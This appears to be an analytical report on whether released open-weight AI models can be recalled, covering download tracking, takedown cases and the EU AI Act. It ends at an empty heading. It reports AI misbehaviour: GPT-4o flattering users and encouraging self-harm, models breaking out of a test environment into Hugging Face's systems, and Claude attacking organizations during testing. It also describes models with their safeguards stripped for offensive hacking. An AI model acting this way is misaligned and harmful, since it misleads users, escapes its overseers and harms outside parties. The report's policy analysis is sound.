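Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the publisher doesn't know who has them and can't change them remotely. It can't really take them back either, because someone who returns a file can keep a copy. Toaster makers and the volunteers behind Log4j face some of the same difficulties. Unlike a toaster, though, a model can be copied, and some people may want it because it is dangerous.

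### From upload to local copy

Suppose a company publishes a model and learns a month later that it is dangerous. The company uploaded the weights from its account on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, so the platform has a record of who published them and when. It also identifies the file by a SHA-256 hash, computed from the file's contents, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*. At upload, these records are about as good as a car maker's when a car leaves the factory.

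Records of who has a model get much worse at the first download. The download count on a model's page measures requests to the platform's server, not the number of people who downloaded the model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server counts each request for certain files, by default a small settings file named config.json. A request counts even if it asks only for information about the file. A program that checks for a newer version whenever it starts can therefore raise the count every day without downloading the weights again.

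The download count can also be too low. A university that downloads a model once and copies it to 200 computers adds a single download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. The model is too large for most home computers, so automated requests probably account for much of that figure, and nobody can work out from it how many people have the file.

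Publishers can pay for more detail. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organizations on a paid plan can export daily totals, which still include repeat downloads by the same user. A further paid add-on exports a log with one line per request, including the time, country, and region or city. Each line identifies the user only by a scrambled ID that the publisher can't unscramble, or by a scrambled internet address if the user hadn't logged in. A publisher could use the log to estimate how many accounts in each country had fetched a faulty file and decide where to publicize a warning, but it couldn't write to the account holders.

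The platform is better able to warn users, much as Amazon was with the hair dryers that other firms sold through its website. It presumably has an email address for each registered user, so it could contact those who were logged in when they downloaded the model. But the log has a separate entry for users who weren't logged in, so people can evidently download public models without an account. Some publishers make users register first, but this identifies only the first person to receive the file.

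After the download, the only record of a copy may be on the user's own computer. Some organizations also run a mirror, a server that downloads a model once and supplies it to all of their machines. The platform then records one download, however many machines use the file. According to *hf cli integration*, a guide to the mirror program Pulp, models stored on the mirror remain usable when Hugging Face is unavailable. This is useful during network failures, but it also keeps a model available after the platform has deleted it.

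### Compressed and altered copies

Many people who want a model can't run the full-size file, so somebody compresses it by rounding each weight to fewer digits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, while a compressed version of one such model, Mistral-7B, takes up 4.4. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared samples of that version's weights with the original's on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The compressed version scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

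By that measure, it is nearly the same model, but its hash is completely different. A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters computed from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one digit in the file produces an unrelated one. Hashes are therefore excellent for finding exact copies. A platform can search everything it stores for a recalled file, and a user can check a local file against a recall notice without the publisher's help. But all exact copies have the same hash, so, like a drug's lot number and unlike a VIN, it identifies an affected file without distinguishing one person's copy from another's.

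Part of an altered file can sometimes still be matched to the original. According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, the platform splits files into pieces of about 64 kilobytes and detects repeated ones, so if someone changed only one part of a file, the other pieces would still match. This helps less when changes are scattered through the file, as they can be after further training. At two bytes per weight, each piece holds about 32,000 weights. If training altered only one weight in 10,000, at random, a given piece would have about a 4% chance (0.9999³²⁰⁰⁰) of staying the same.

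Most models on these platforms are altered versions of other models. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, counted 447,457 further-trained language models on Hugging Face in early 2025, 99.64% of the total. They found that such models usually differ only slightly from their originals, so comparing the weights directly can often reveal the relationship. But this requires access to the suspect file, which outsiders don't have if it is on a private computer.

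The published family trees are incomplete. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct derivatives. Five were further-trained models and the rest were compressed versions. IBM could look these up because their uploaders had named the parent model. The platform doesn't require or verify this, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that over 60% of models there have no documented parent. Some are presumably original models with no parent to document, but the list doesn't separate them from the derivatives.

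Even with a complete family tree, it wouldn't always be clear which derivatives to recall. A car either contains a Takata inflator or it doesn't. A merged model, by contrast, may be a weighted average of two others:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = 0.6\,w_A + 0.4\,w_B$$

If the publisher recalls model B, the merged model might have the same fault, a weaker form of it, or none. Further training can also remove a fault or make it worse. Somebody would have to test each derivative, and its uploader may be an anonymous hobbyist with no duty to test it.

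### Five kinds of product compared

The table below compares open weights with the products covered so far. "Supported software" means programs that the maker still updates, such as Windows 11. The first six rows are the conditions for a recall. The last two are features that can make up for an unmet condition. For example, patients eventually use up a bad lot of tablets even if nobody collects it.

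| | Vehicles | Consumer goods | Drugs | Supported software | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected units are identifiable | Yes, by VIN | Often only by model or batch | By lot, until the pharmacist repackages the tablets | By version, if the user knows the program is there | Exact copies by hash; altered copies only by comparing weights |
| A responsible firm is within reach | Usually | Often not, for small overseas sellers | Usually | Usually, while support lasts | Sometimes for the original, often not for derivatives |
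| Someone can contact the holder | Yes, through state registers | Rarely, except for online or registered purchases | Pharmacies can, but often don't know the lot | Often through the program itself | The platform can contact some downloaders, but not later holders |
| The holder has a reason to act | A free repair and a safer car | A refund, often small | The patient's own health | Updating takes little effort | Depends on the fault and on what the holder wants |
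| The remedy makes the unit harmless | Usually | Yes, if the owner accepts a repair or disposes of it | Yes, if the patient stops taking it safely | Yes, if the update works | Only if the holder deletes or replaces every copy |
| No new units appear | The maker and new-car dealers stop sales | Shops stop sales, but some used goods slip through | Pharmacies stop dispensing | The maker stops offering the old version | Any holder can make more |
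| Old units disappear with time | Slowly | At very different speeds | Within months for most medicines | Updates replace them | No |
| The maker has an update channel | On some newer cars | Rarely | No | Yes | None built into the file |

Toasters have no owner register either, but a shop could record who buys each one, and online shops do. Someone who has a model file can give another person a copy without a shop, a payment or a delivery address, so there is often no transaction to record. Patients aren't on a recall register either, but they have to return to a pharmacy for more tablets, while someone with a working model file never needs to return to the publisher or the platform.

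A recall also normally takes the product away from its holder, as when customers returned their Galaxy Note 7 phones to Samsung. A person who "returns" a model file may still have a copy on another drive. A buyer can photograph a hair dryer with its cord cut off as proof of destruction, but a video of someone deleting a file doesn't show whether they have a backup. The publisher can't offer a refund as an incentive either, since most people paid nothing for the weights.

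*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against relying on restrictions on access, likens open weights to encryption software rather than to centrifuges. A government can look for and count the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, but it can't do the same with a file that people can send anywhere instantly.

Weights don't wear out or expire. Most users do switch to better models without being told to, as they have with models that were impressive in 2024. This is the nearest thing weights have to an expiration date, but it works poorly for dangerous models. An old model can still do anything dangerous it could do before, and if newer models have stronger safeguards, a person who wants help with a crime has a reason to keep the old one.

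A copied model file has no update channel, so the publisher depends on users to install any correction. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss-120b with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. After outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded.

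A publisher of open weights can replace the file on the platform, and some programs will fetch the new one if they are online and set to use the latest version. This is a weak update channel, and the user can switch it off. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes an offline setting that stops a program from contacting the platform, so that it loads only files already stored on the computer. Many people have good reasons for using this setting, such as keeping medical records away from the internet. They will not receive a correction unless somebody copies it onto the computer.

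### Who would respond to a recall notice?

Drivers may neglect a recall because the repair is inconvenient, but they rarely want the defect. An owner who has a faulty air bag replaced gets a safer car for free. However, if a publisher releases a corrected model that refuses to write scam messages, that version is worse for someone who uses the model to write them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, distinguishes accidents from misuse. One accident it describes is a developer unintentionally weakening a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data. Another is a flaw in a popular model spreading to the many products built on it. Most developers in these situations would want to know about the problem, so a recall notice could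 do some good.

A recall that removes most copies of a model may not remove most of the danger. Suppose 9,900 people use a model honestly and 100 use it for fraud, and after a recall notice 90% of the honest users delete it but none of the fraudsters do. The recall has removed 8,910 of the 10,000 copies, a completion rate of 89%, well above the 65.8% average for vehicles. That removes most of the danger if the fault was that the model gave wrong medical doses in one language, but not if the fault was that it wrote unusually convincing scam messages, because all 100 fraudsters still have it.

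A recall notice could even increase misuse by telling malicious users which model will help them. The publisher could leave out the details, but honest users would then have less reason to take the warning seriously. Car makers don't have this dilemma, because describing a faulty air bag in detail doesn't make people want one.

Ability matters as well as motive. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use a model into four groups:

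- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and don't alter the weights
- skilled developers, who can alter a model with publicly available tools and a single powerful machine
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build systems around it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computers are comparable to a model developer's.

Ordinary users, and not only the last two groups, can misuse a model even if its safeguards are hard to remove. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. A recall that reached every ordinary user of the original model would miss the altered version.

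### What happens to the copies that remain

Some illustrative figures help show how a car differs from a file. Suppose a maker repairs 70% of a million recalled cars, leaving 300,000 dangerous ones. If the maker has stopped selling them, that number can only fall. If owners scrap 5% of the remaining cars each year, about 180,000 will be left after ten years.

Suppose there are 10,000 copies of a dangerous model and a recall deletes 99% of them, which would be an extraordinary success. If people share the remaining 100 copies and the number keeps doubling, there will be 12,800 after seven doublings, more than before the recall.

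More generally, if the recall deletes a share *d* of the copies, the number of doublings needed to replace them is

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1-d}\right)$$

After 99% of copies are deleted, the rest must double 6.6 times to restore the original number; after 99.9% are deleted, they must double 10 times. If the number of copies doubles every month, finding nine out of ten of the copies left after a 99% recall would delay the recovery by only a little over three months. Slowing the spread could delay it much longer. If copies doubled every four months, recovery from the 99% recall would take almost 27 months. So once most copies are gone, it may be better to make the rest hard to share than to keep hunting for them.

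The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that copies keep doubling. Growth slows once most people who want the file have it. The 100 surviving copies might sit on forgotten hard drives, but only one holder has to post the model publicly for everyone else to get it again. If each of the 100 holders independently had a 5% chance of posting it, the chance that none would is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

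10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that 3,471 models with their safeguards removed had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times each, and that such copies persist after the original upload disappears.

### Other recalls are incomplete too

Someone could fairly object that this holds AI models to a standard no other product meets. About a third of recalled vehicles remain unrepaired, and in the CPSC's set of cases, firms could document a remedy for only about 6% of the units that consumers held. Vulnerable copies of Log4j may be around for a decade. Yet people don't usually consider these recalls and repairs pointless. Removing even half the copies of a dangerous model might also be worthwhile, if a platform could do it.

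The objection is a good one, and it affects how to read the many statements that open weights cannot be recalled. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, listed the inability to decommission open-weight models as a source of risk and noted that it also applies to leaked weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, wrote that such models come with "no undo button." Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, state that there is no way to roll back all existing copies.

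Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional," meaning that a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Their framework includes no way to reverse the release of a model that developers later decide is unacceptably dangerous, and relies instead on measures across the wider ecosystem. Z.ai publishes open weights itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

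These statements are correct about retrieving *every* copy, but a recall that removes only some copies could still reduce misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. Motivated people can still get the model if someone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

Still, the copies that a recall misses can undo its benefits in a way that unrepaired cars do not. Replacing a faulty air bag protects the people in that car, whatever happens to the other cars. Deleting a fraudster's copy of a model achieves little if the fraudster can download another. Removing half the copies in use might remove roughly half the danger from an accidental fault but almost none of the danger from deliberate misuse, because the people who most want the model will find one of the remaining copies.

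The number of copies is also a poor guide to how much harm each can do. One person can run a model thousands of times, or put it on a server for other people to use. A single remaining copy could therefore do more harm than many faulty toasters, though most will probably do none.

The most capable models may be easier to recall because of their size. Tse and colleagues note that running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so misuse of them is more likely to come from well-resourced groups. With fewer people able to use such a model, the honest users might be easier to reach, and many would be companies with technical staff who read security notices. But compression lets people run a model on less powerful machines than its developer used, and a well-resourced group that wants the model for harm is the kind of holder least likely to respond to a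 recall.

A recall is more likely to work with careless users of ordinary software. A small business that has built a faulty model into its customer service system may not know about the fault. The Log4j response showed that such organizations will work hard to fix a problem once they understand it and can find the affected copies. Even then, as Tse and colleagues stress, a correction to an open-weight model works only if the developers using it choose to adopt it.

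*The Open-Weight Paradox* also objects that restricting access moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. This is plausible for determined users, who may switch to private file sharing, where researchers can't count uploads, but less so for casual users, many of whom may give up if a model becomes harder to download. Which effect is larger depends on how many people want the model badly enough to keep looking.

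## What happened when released models were taken down?

Developers and hosting platforms have taken down released models for reasons ranging from a missed safety test to pressure from payment companies. Taking down an open-weight model is a withdrawal rather than a recall, because people who downloaded it keep their copies. In the best-known cases, other people re-uploaded the model within hours or weeks. It's much harder to establish how many fewer people used it after the takedown.

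### The GPT-4o rollback

A developer that holds the only copies of a model can correct all of them at once. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that user feedback and internal signals had made the model's sycophancy clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night, staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's message. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and about 24 hours later every user had it without having to read a notice or install anything.

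OpenAI was much better at reversing the update than at catching the model's flattery before release. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. The company then noticed the problem within days, partly because it could watch how people were using the model. The publisher of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own computers.

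Hosted models have the disadvantage that they can change while keeping the same name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model was called GPT-4o throughout the episode, so users couldn't tell which version they had. Researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. With an open-weight model, anyone can check which version they have from the file's hash.

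### What a developer can do while it controls access

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for handling such incidents, listed five kinds of correction:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- restricting what it can do, for example by filtering out dangerous answers
- prohibiting certain uses, such as those where a failure could cause serious harm
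- shutting the model down, temporarily or for good.

A developer can combine these measures, for example by keeping a model running for hospitals while suspending it for everyone else. But each measure requires control over access, and O'Brien and colleagues considered them largely unenforceable for open models. They therefore advised developers of the most advanced models to keep that control.

They also worried that companies would hesitate to shut down a model that many other products depended on. Two early shutdowns avoided this problem because they happened quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up.

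Later evidence supports the worry. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code changes that moved programs off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model should already have been failing. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which were retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. The data leave out programs that nobody ever fixed, but they overstate the disruption somewhat in another way, because only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to something broken.

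Providers can notify account holders directly by email, yet most developers still acted late. Kim found that the email sometimes goes to a contractor who set up the account, so the developer learns of the shutdown from an error message. When the model is dangerous, a missed email matters less than a missed notice in a car recall, because the old model stops working whether or not anyone reads the email.

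### WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a language model built on one from the French company Mistral AI, and deleted it a few hours later. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before release, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot.

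Copies of the model spread even though Microsoft took it down after a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had already put it on its own servers and kept offering it. OctoAI said interest surged among people who assumed the model was toxic. If so, the takedown attracted the people most likely to misuse it. But OctoAI gave no figures, and it had a commercial interest in the model's popularity.

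OctoAI also had a testing firm, Vijil, test WizardLM-2 for toxicity. Vijil gave the model 9,900 prompts, many chosen to provoke insults, threats or sexual content, and reported a score of 98.33 out of 100. It reported 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an earlier Mistral chat model, but that score must be a mistake, because Mixtral passed at least 95.4% of the prompts in every category. Mixtral's category scores average 98.5, slightly higher than WizardLM-2's score.

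So WizardLM-2 was probably about as well behaved in this respect as a chat model already in use. The test didn't cover other dangers, such as help with crimes. The case is good evidence of how fast copies of a model can spread beyond the reach of a takedown, but there is little sign that the spread of WizardLM-2 did much harm.

Microsoft had a clearer reason to act in 2025. On August 25 it released VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech by up to four speakers. It removed the program's code less than two weeks later. Microsoft (2025) explained in a notice on the project's page that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no details. Volunteers had put up a backup by September 4, the day before the notice.

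A Hugging Face account named *backups* held part of VibeVoice alongside copies of models from other companies, including DeepSeek. Its owner seems to have been saving models as a precaution. Honest users also have reasons to save copies, because programs that automatically fetch a model stop working when it is deleted, whereas a yanked software package remains available to projects that need that exact version.

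### The Civitai archive

Civitai is a website for sharing image-generating models. Many of its files are small add-ons that teach a larger model to draw one person, and people have used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 models of real people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on AI models of real people. It gave uploaders "a short period of time" before deleting the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had started organizing an archive earlier that month, when Civitai first said that its rules would have to change. They copied the models, uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model", and built a separate website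 to track them. Advance notice is fair to people with lawful uses for a model, but here it also gave the archivists time to copy the models.

The same report says that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the archivists had restored roughly a tenth of them to Hugging Face. Most of the deleted models did not reappear there, which is some of the better evidence that a takedown can have some effect. But the restored models could account for much more than a tenth of the use, because volunteers probably saved popular models first. They were also still adding files, and there may be more copies on other sites and private computers.

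Two researchers at the University of Zurich had recorded the SHA-256 hash of each deleted model, and 404 Media used their list to trace the new uploads. Hugging Face could have found exact copies the same way, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the platform left some of the models up for nearly five months despite multiple requests.

The two platforms' different rules may have been part of the difficulty. *Video Deepfake Abuse* says the models breached Hugging Face's ban on sexual content created without consent. 404 Media noted that the policy did not explicitly prohibit models of real people, and that a few of the models, such as two of Vladimir Putin, could be used for satire. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that Hugging Face also relies partly on users to report violations, but a visitor who sees a file called "Test model" has little reason to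 report it.

### How many banned models survive?

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 8,318 image models on one archive that their makers advertised for uses that major platforms prohibit or restrict, mainly sexual content and copyrighted characters. Civitai had already removed 997 of these, or 12%. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual image models that 4chan users had shared through an archive that the study deliberately does not name. The original platform had deleted 63% of these models at least once, but they were still available.

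Neither figure measures how often banned models survived. The 12% is the share of archived models that Civitai had banned. A survival rate would require the total number of models of this kind that Civitai banned. If that total were 2,000, the 997 survivors would be about half of it, but if it were 20,000, they would be about 5%. The 4chan study collected only links that still worked, so its data could not include models that had disappeared completely.

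Wang and colleagues also looked at an earlier tightening of Civitai's rules, on April 23, 2025. The next day, the archive added a large batch of models from Civitai. The researchers suggest that developers were moving to a more tolerant site, but since so many models arrived on one day, it seems more likely that a few archivists copied them in bulk.

The new rules don't seem to have discouraged uploads to Civitai itself. The study found 451 new models of the prohibited or restricted kinds there in April and 446 in May. But the researchers collected their data up to May 2026, so these counts presumably leave out models that Civitai had deleted by then, and the actual number of uploads could have changed more.

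The archive was vulnerable because it relied on Hugging Face to store many of its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could disrupt much of the archive by acting against a few hundred users. It would also have to delete duplicates, because two of the collections held the same 9,982 files, and deleting only one collection would leave them all available.

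### The GLM-5.3 derivative

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Someone had stripped out the safeguards and marketed the result for offensive cyber use. The derivative clearly fell under Hugging Face's ban on models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or write malicious code.

Similar models stayed up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another GLM-5.3 derivative from the same uploader, also without GLM-5.3's usual safeguards but with no mention of cyberattacks in its name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other uploaders also remained, even though their descriptions advertised offensive hacking. In July, Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as uncensored or similar. The company didn't respond to questions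 about why it had removed one model and not the others.

Removing one of several near-identical models from a website probably has almost no effect on attackers, who can download another from the same site. Uploaders may also learn to choose blander names. The ordinary GLM-5.3 is capable enough to be useful to attackers. In a September test by Anthropic, it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

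There is an argument for Hugging Face's restraint. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that using a model without them doesn't make someone a criminal. Security staff, for example, may want a model that will help them attack their own systems. Hugging Face's rule depends on what a model is designed for, which a platform can rarely judge from the weights alone.

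This doesn't explain why models that openly advertised offensive hacking stayed up. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards on their own, but saw a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. On that view, a platform should remove all such models or at least explain its exceptions, because people with little skill will use whichever are left.

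### Peer-to-peer archives

The Civitai archivists still needed a company to store their files. In 2026, several groups built peer-to-peer archives to avoid relying on one. In a peer-to-peer network, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. The recipients' computers can then pass the pieces on, and each recipient can use a hash to check that the file matches the original. A platform can delete only its own copy, and a legal order to remove a model is effective only if someone is able to carry it out.

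Many supporters want such a system for ordinary reasons. According to AI-Radar, the team behind one network was responding to fears that a government might restrict access to certain models, such as Chinese ones. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has added to the unease, and *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* mentions concern that new owners could change the platform's policies.

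*The Permissionless Catch-22* (2026), an essay about archives in general, gives a sympathetic hypothetical example in which powerful politicians try to suppress satire with false copyright claims and lawsuits. A nonprofit that collected the satire could be sued into bankruptcy, so its founders might turn to a peer-to-peer design. The same design would also protect a model that helps people commit fraud.

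Peer-to-peer copies aren't permanent either. A file remains available only while somebody keeps sharing it, and a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so unpopular ones may vanish. Some of the new archives still use Hugging Face as a source. If the platform deletes a model, downloads from these archives could slow down, or fail if no user has a complete copy. Reports on the networks describe their aims and design but don't include reliable usage figures, so it's too early to say how much these networks weaken a takedown.

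### Do takedowns reduce use?

A takedown probably reduces casual use, since some people will give up when a familiar page disappears. The evidence is anecdotal, and there doesn't seem to be a published study of how far a model's total use fell after its removal.

Downloads from the deleted page fall to zero, but some users switch to copies. Suppose a model had 10,000 downloads a month before the takedown and its known copies have 3,000 a month afterward. Downloads appear to have fallen by 70%. If copies on other networks account for another 2,000 uncounted downloads a month, the real reduction is 50%.

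Researchers could start by using the data from *Economies of Open Intelligence* to compare downloads of a removed model and its copies with downloads of similar models that stayed up. The data cover weekly downloads of 851,000 Hugging Face models from June 2020 to August 2025. However, the best-known removals are poorly suited to this comparison. WizardLM-2 was online for only a few hours, so there is no earlier level of use to compare with. Microsoft removed VibeVoice just after the data end, and the data don't include downloads from Civitai.

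If the people at risk are casual users, ending hosted access to a model may protect them more than deleting its files. On October 31, 2025, Google announced that its open-weight model Gemma was no longer available on AI Studio, a website where people could try it. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). VentureBeat reported that Google said it had never meant Gemma as a consumer tool. Developers could still download the weights (*Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*).

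Blackburn wanted companies to shut such models down until they could control them. Google's narrower step made some sense for this fault, because a developer who installs Gemma is more likely to know that its answers may be made up than someone who types a question into a website. But with open weights, anyone can offer the model on another website. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering hosted access to 3,930 of the image models in their study, including 1,517 they had found on the archive.

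A takedown can also serve as a public warning, but only to people who see it. Microsoft posted its VibeVoice notice on the project's own page, which people who already had the files had little reason to revisit. News reports on WizardLM-2, the Civitai ban and the GLM-5.3 derivative don't mention any message to past downloaders, and it's unclear whether a platform has ever sent one after removing a model.

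Such a message would have been most useful in May 2026, when a page on Hugging Face posed as the page for OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter model. It included a program that stole information from Windows computers. The page spent 18 hours at the top of the site's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads, according to SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*. Hugging Face removed it after the security firm HiddenLayer warned about it. The removal protected new visitors but not people who had already run the program. Hugging Face could probably have emailed some of them, and they had good reason to act on a warning, unlike a fraudster with a useful model.

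## What can regulators order when a released model proves dangerous?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a company to recall an AI model and fine it for refusing. It gained this power on August 2, 2026, and there is no public sign of its use. No US agency has an equivalent, though three proposals in Congress would create similar powers. All of these powers target developers, but other people hold most copies of a published model.

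### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, part of its online edition of the Act, the Commission may request three kinds of measure from a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with certain duties in the Act
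- measures to reduce risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm in the EU
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Only the risk-reduction measures depend on an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission could request a recall without one. In practice, a recall would probably come late in the process. The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, with formal powers in reserve. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the formal powers as a sequence that starts with information requests, then evaluations, and ends with Article 93.

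The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. This gives a company facing a recall a chance to propose something milder. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

The Commission can back its request with a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. A company with a turnover of €20 million could owe up to €15 million, three-quarters of a year's sales. Before imposing a fine, the Commission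 has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website, providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. This later deadline applies to some of the most widely copied models. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, for example, so until August 2027 the Commission would have weaker grounds for acting against R1 than against a newer model.

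### What would it mean to recall open weights?

The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models that are components of them. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, a recall is any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers (the people and organizations using it) have received it. A withdrawal, as in EU consumer law, aims only to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The consumer definition of a recall does not include disabling, but the addition suits software because a provider can disable a program without moving it.

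The obvious solution is to apply the same definitions to models. They might then work as follows:

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limit who in the EU can use it | Limit who in the EU can download it |
| Withdrawal | Stop offering it to new EU customers | Delete the files from the publisher's own pages and ask platforms to delete other uploads |
| Recall | Shut off access for existing EU users | Ask everyone who has a copy to stop using it |

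The company behind a hosted model can restrict, withdraw or recall it on its own servers. The publisher of open weights can restrict or withdraw the model, at least on the pages it controls. It cannot retrieve or disable ordinary copies, so a recall would have to mean taking the model out of service, which only the people or organizations holding those copies can do.

Even so, the publisher might be able to comply, because the definition covers measures *aiming* at a result, whether or not they achieve it. A publisher could delete its files, ask hosting platforms to email registered downloaders, write to the business users it knows about and publish the hashes of the affected files. Since the fine requires intent or negligence, a publisher that did all this would have a good defense even if thousands of copies kept running. An American consumer recall similarly counts as a recall even if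 no unit comes back. No court has decided whether these measures would be enough.

A recall defined in this way would also miss copies that people run at home for personal, non-professional reasons, because those people aren't deployers. Article 93 applies only to providers, and the Act's definition of a distributor refers to AI systems, not models. The Commission therefore can't use Article 93 to make a hosting platform warn downloaders, as the CPSC made Amazon warn its customers, unless the platform is itself the provider. Otherwise, it could only have the provider ask the platform for help.

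### Information requests, but no recalls

On September 11, 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, judged a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Reporters had asked about incidents involving AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic had reported that Claude attacked three organizations during testing.

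So far the Commission has requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, Cornelißen reports. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

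Even if these cases end in an Article 93 request, they will provide little guidance on open weights, because the models were on their developers' own servers and the developers could shut them down. The incidents also happened during testing, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to them, since it exempts research.

An open letter summarized in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has also recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced. A contested recall would take up a lot of staff time.

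### Three proposals in Congress

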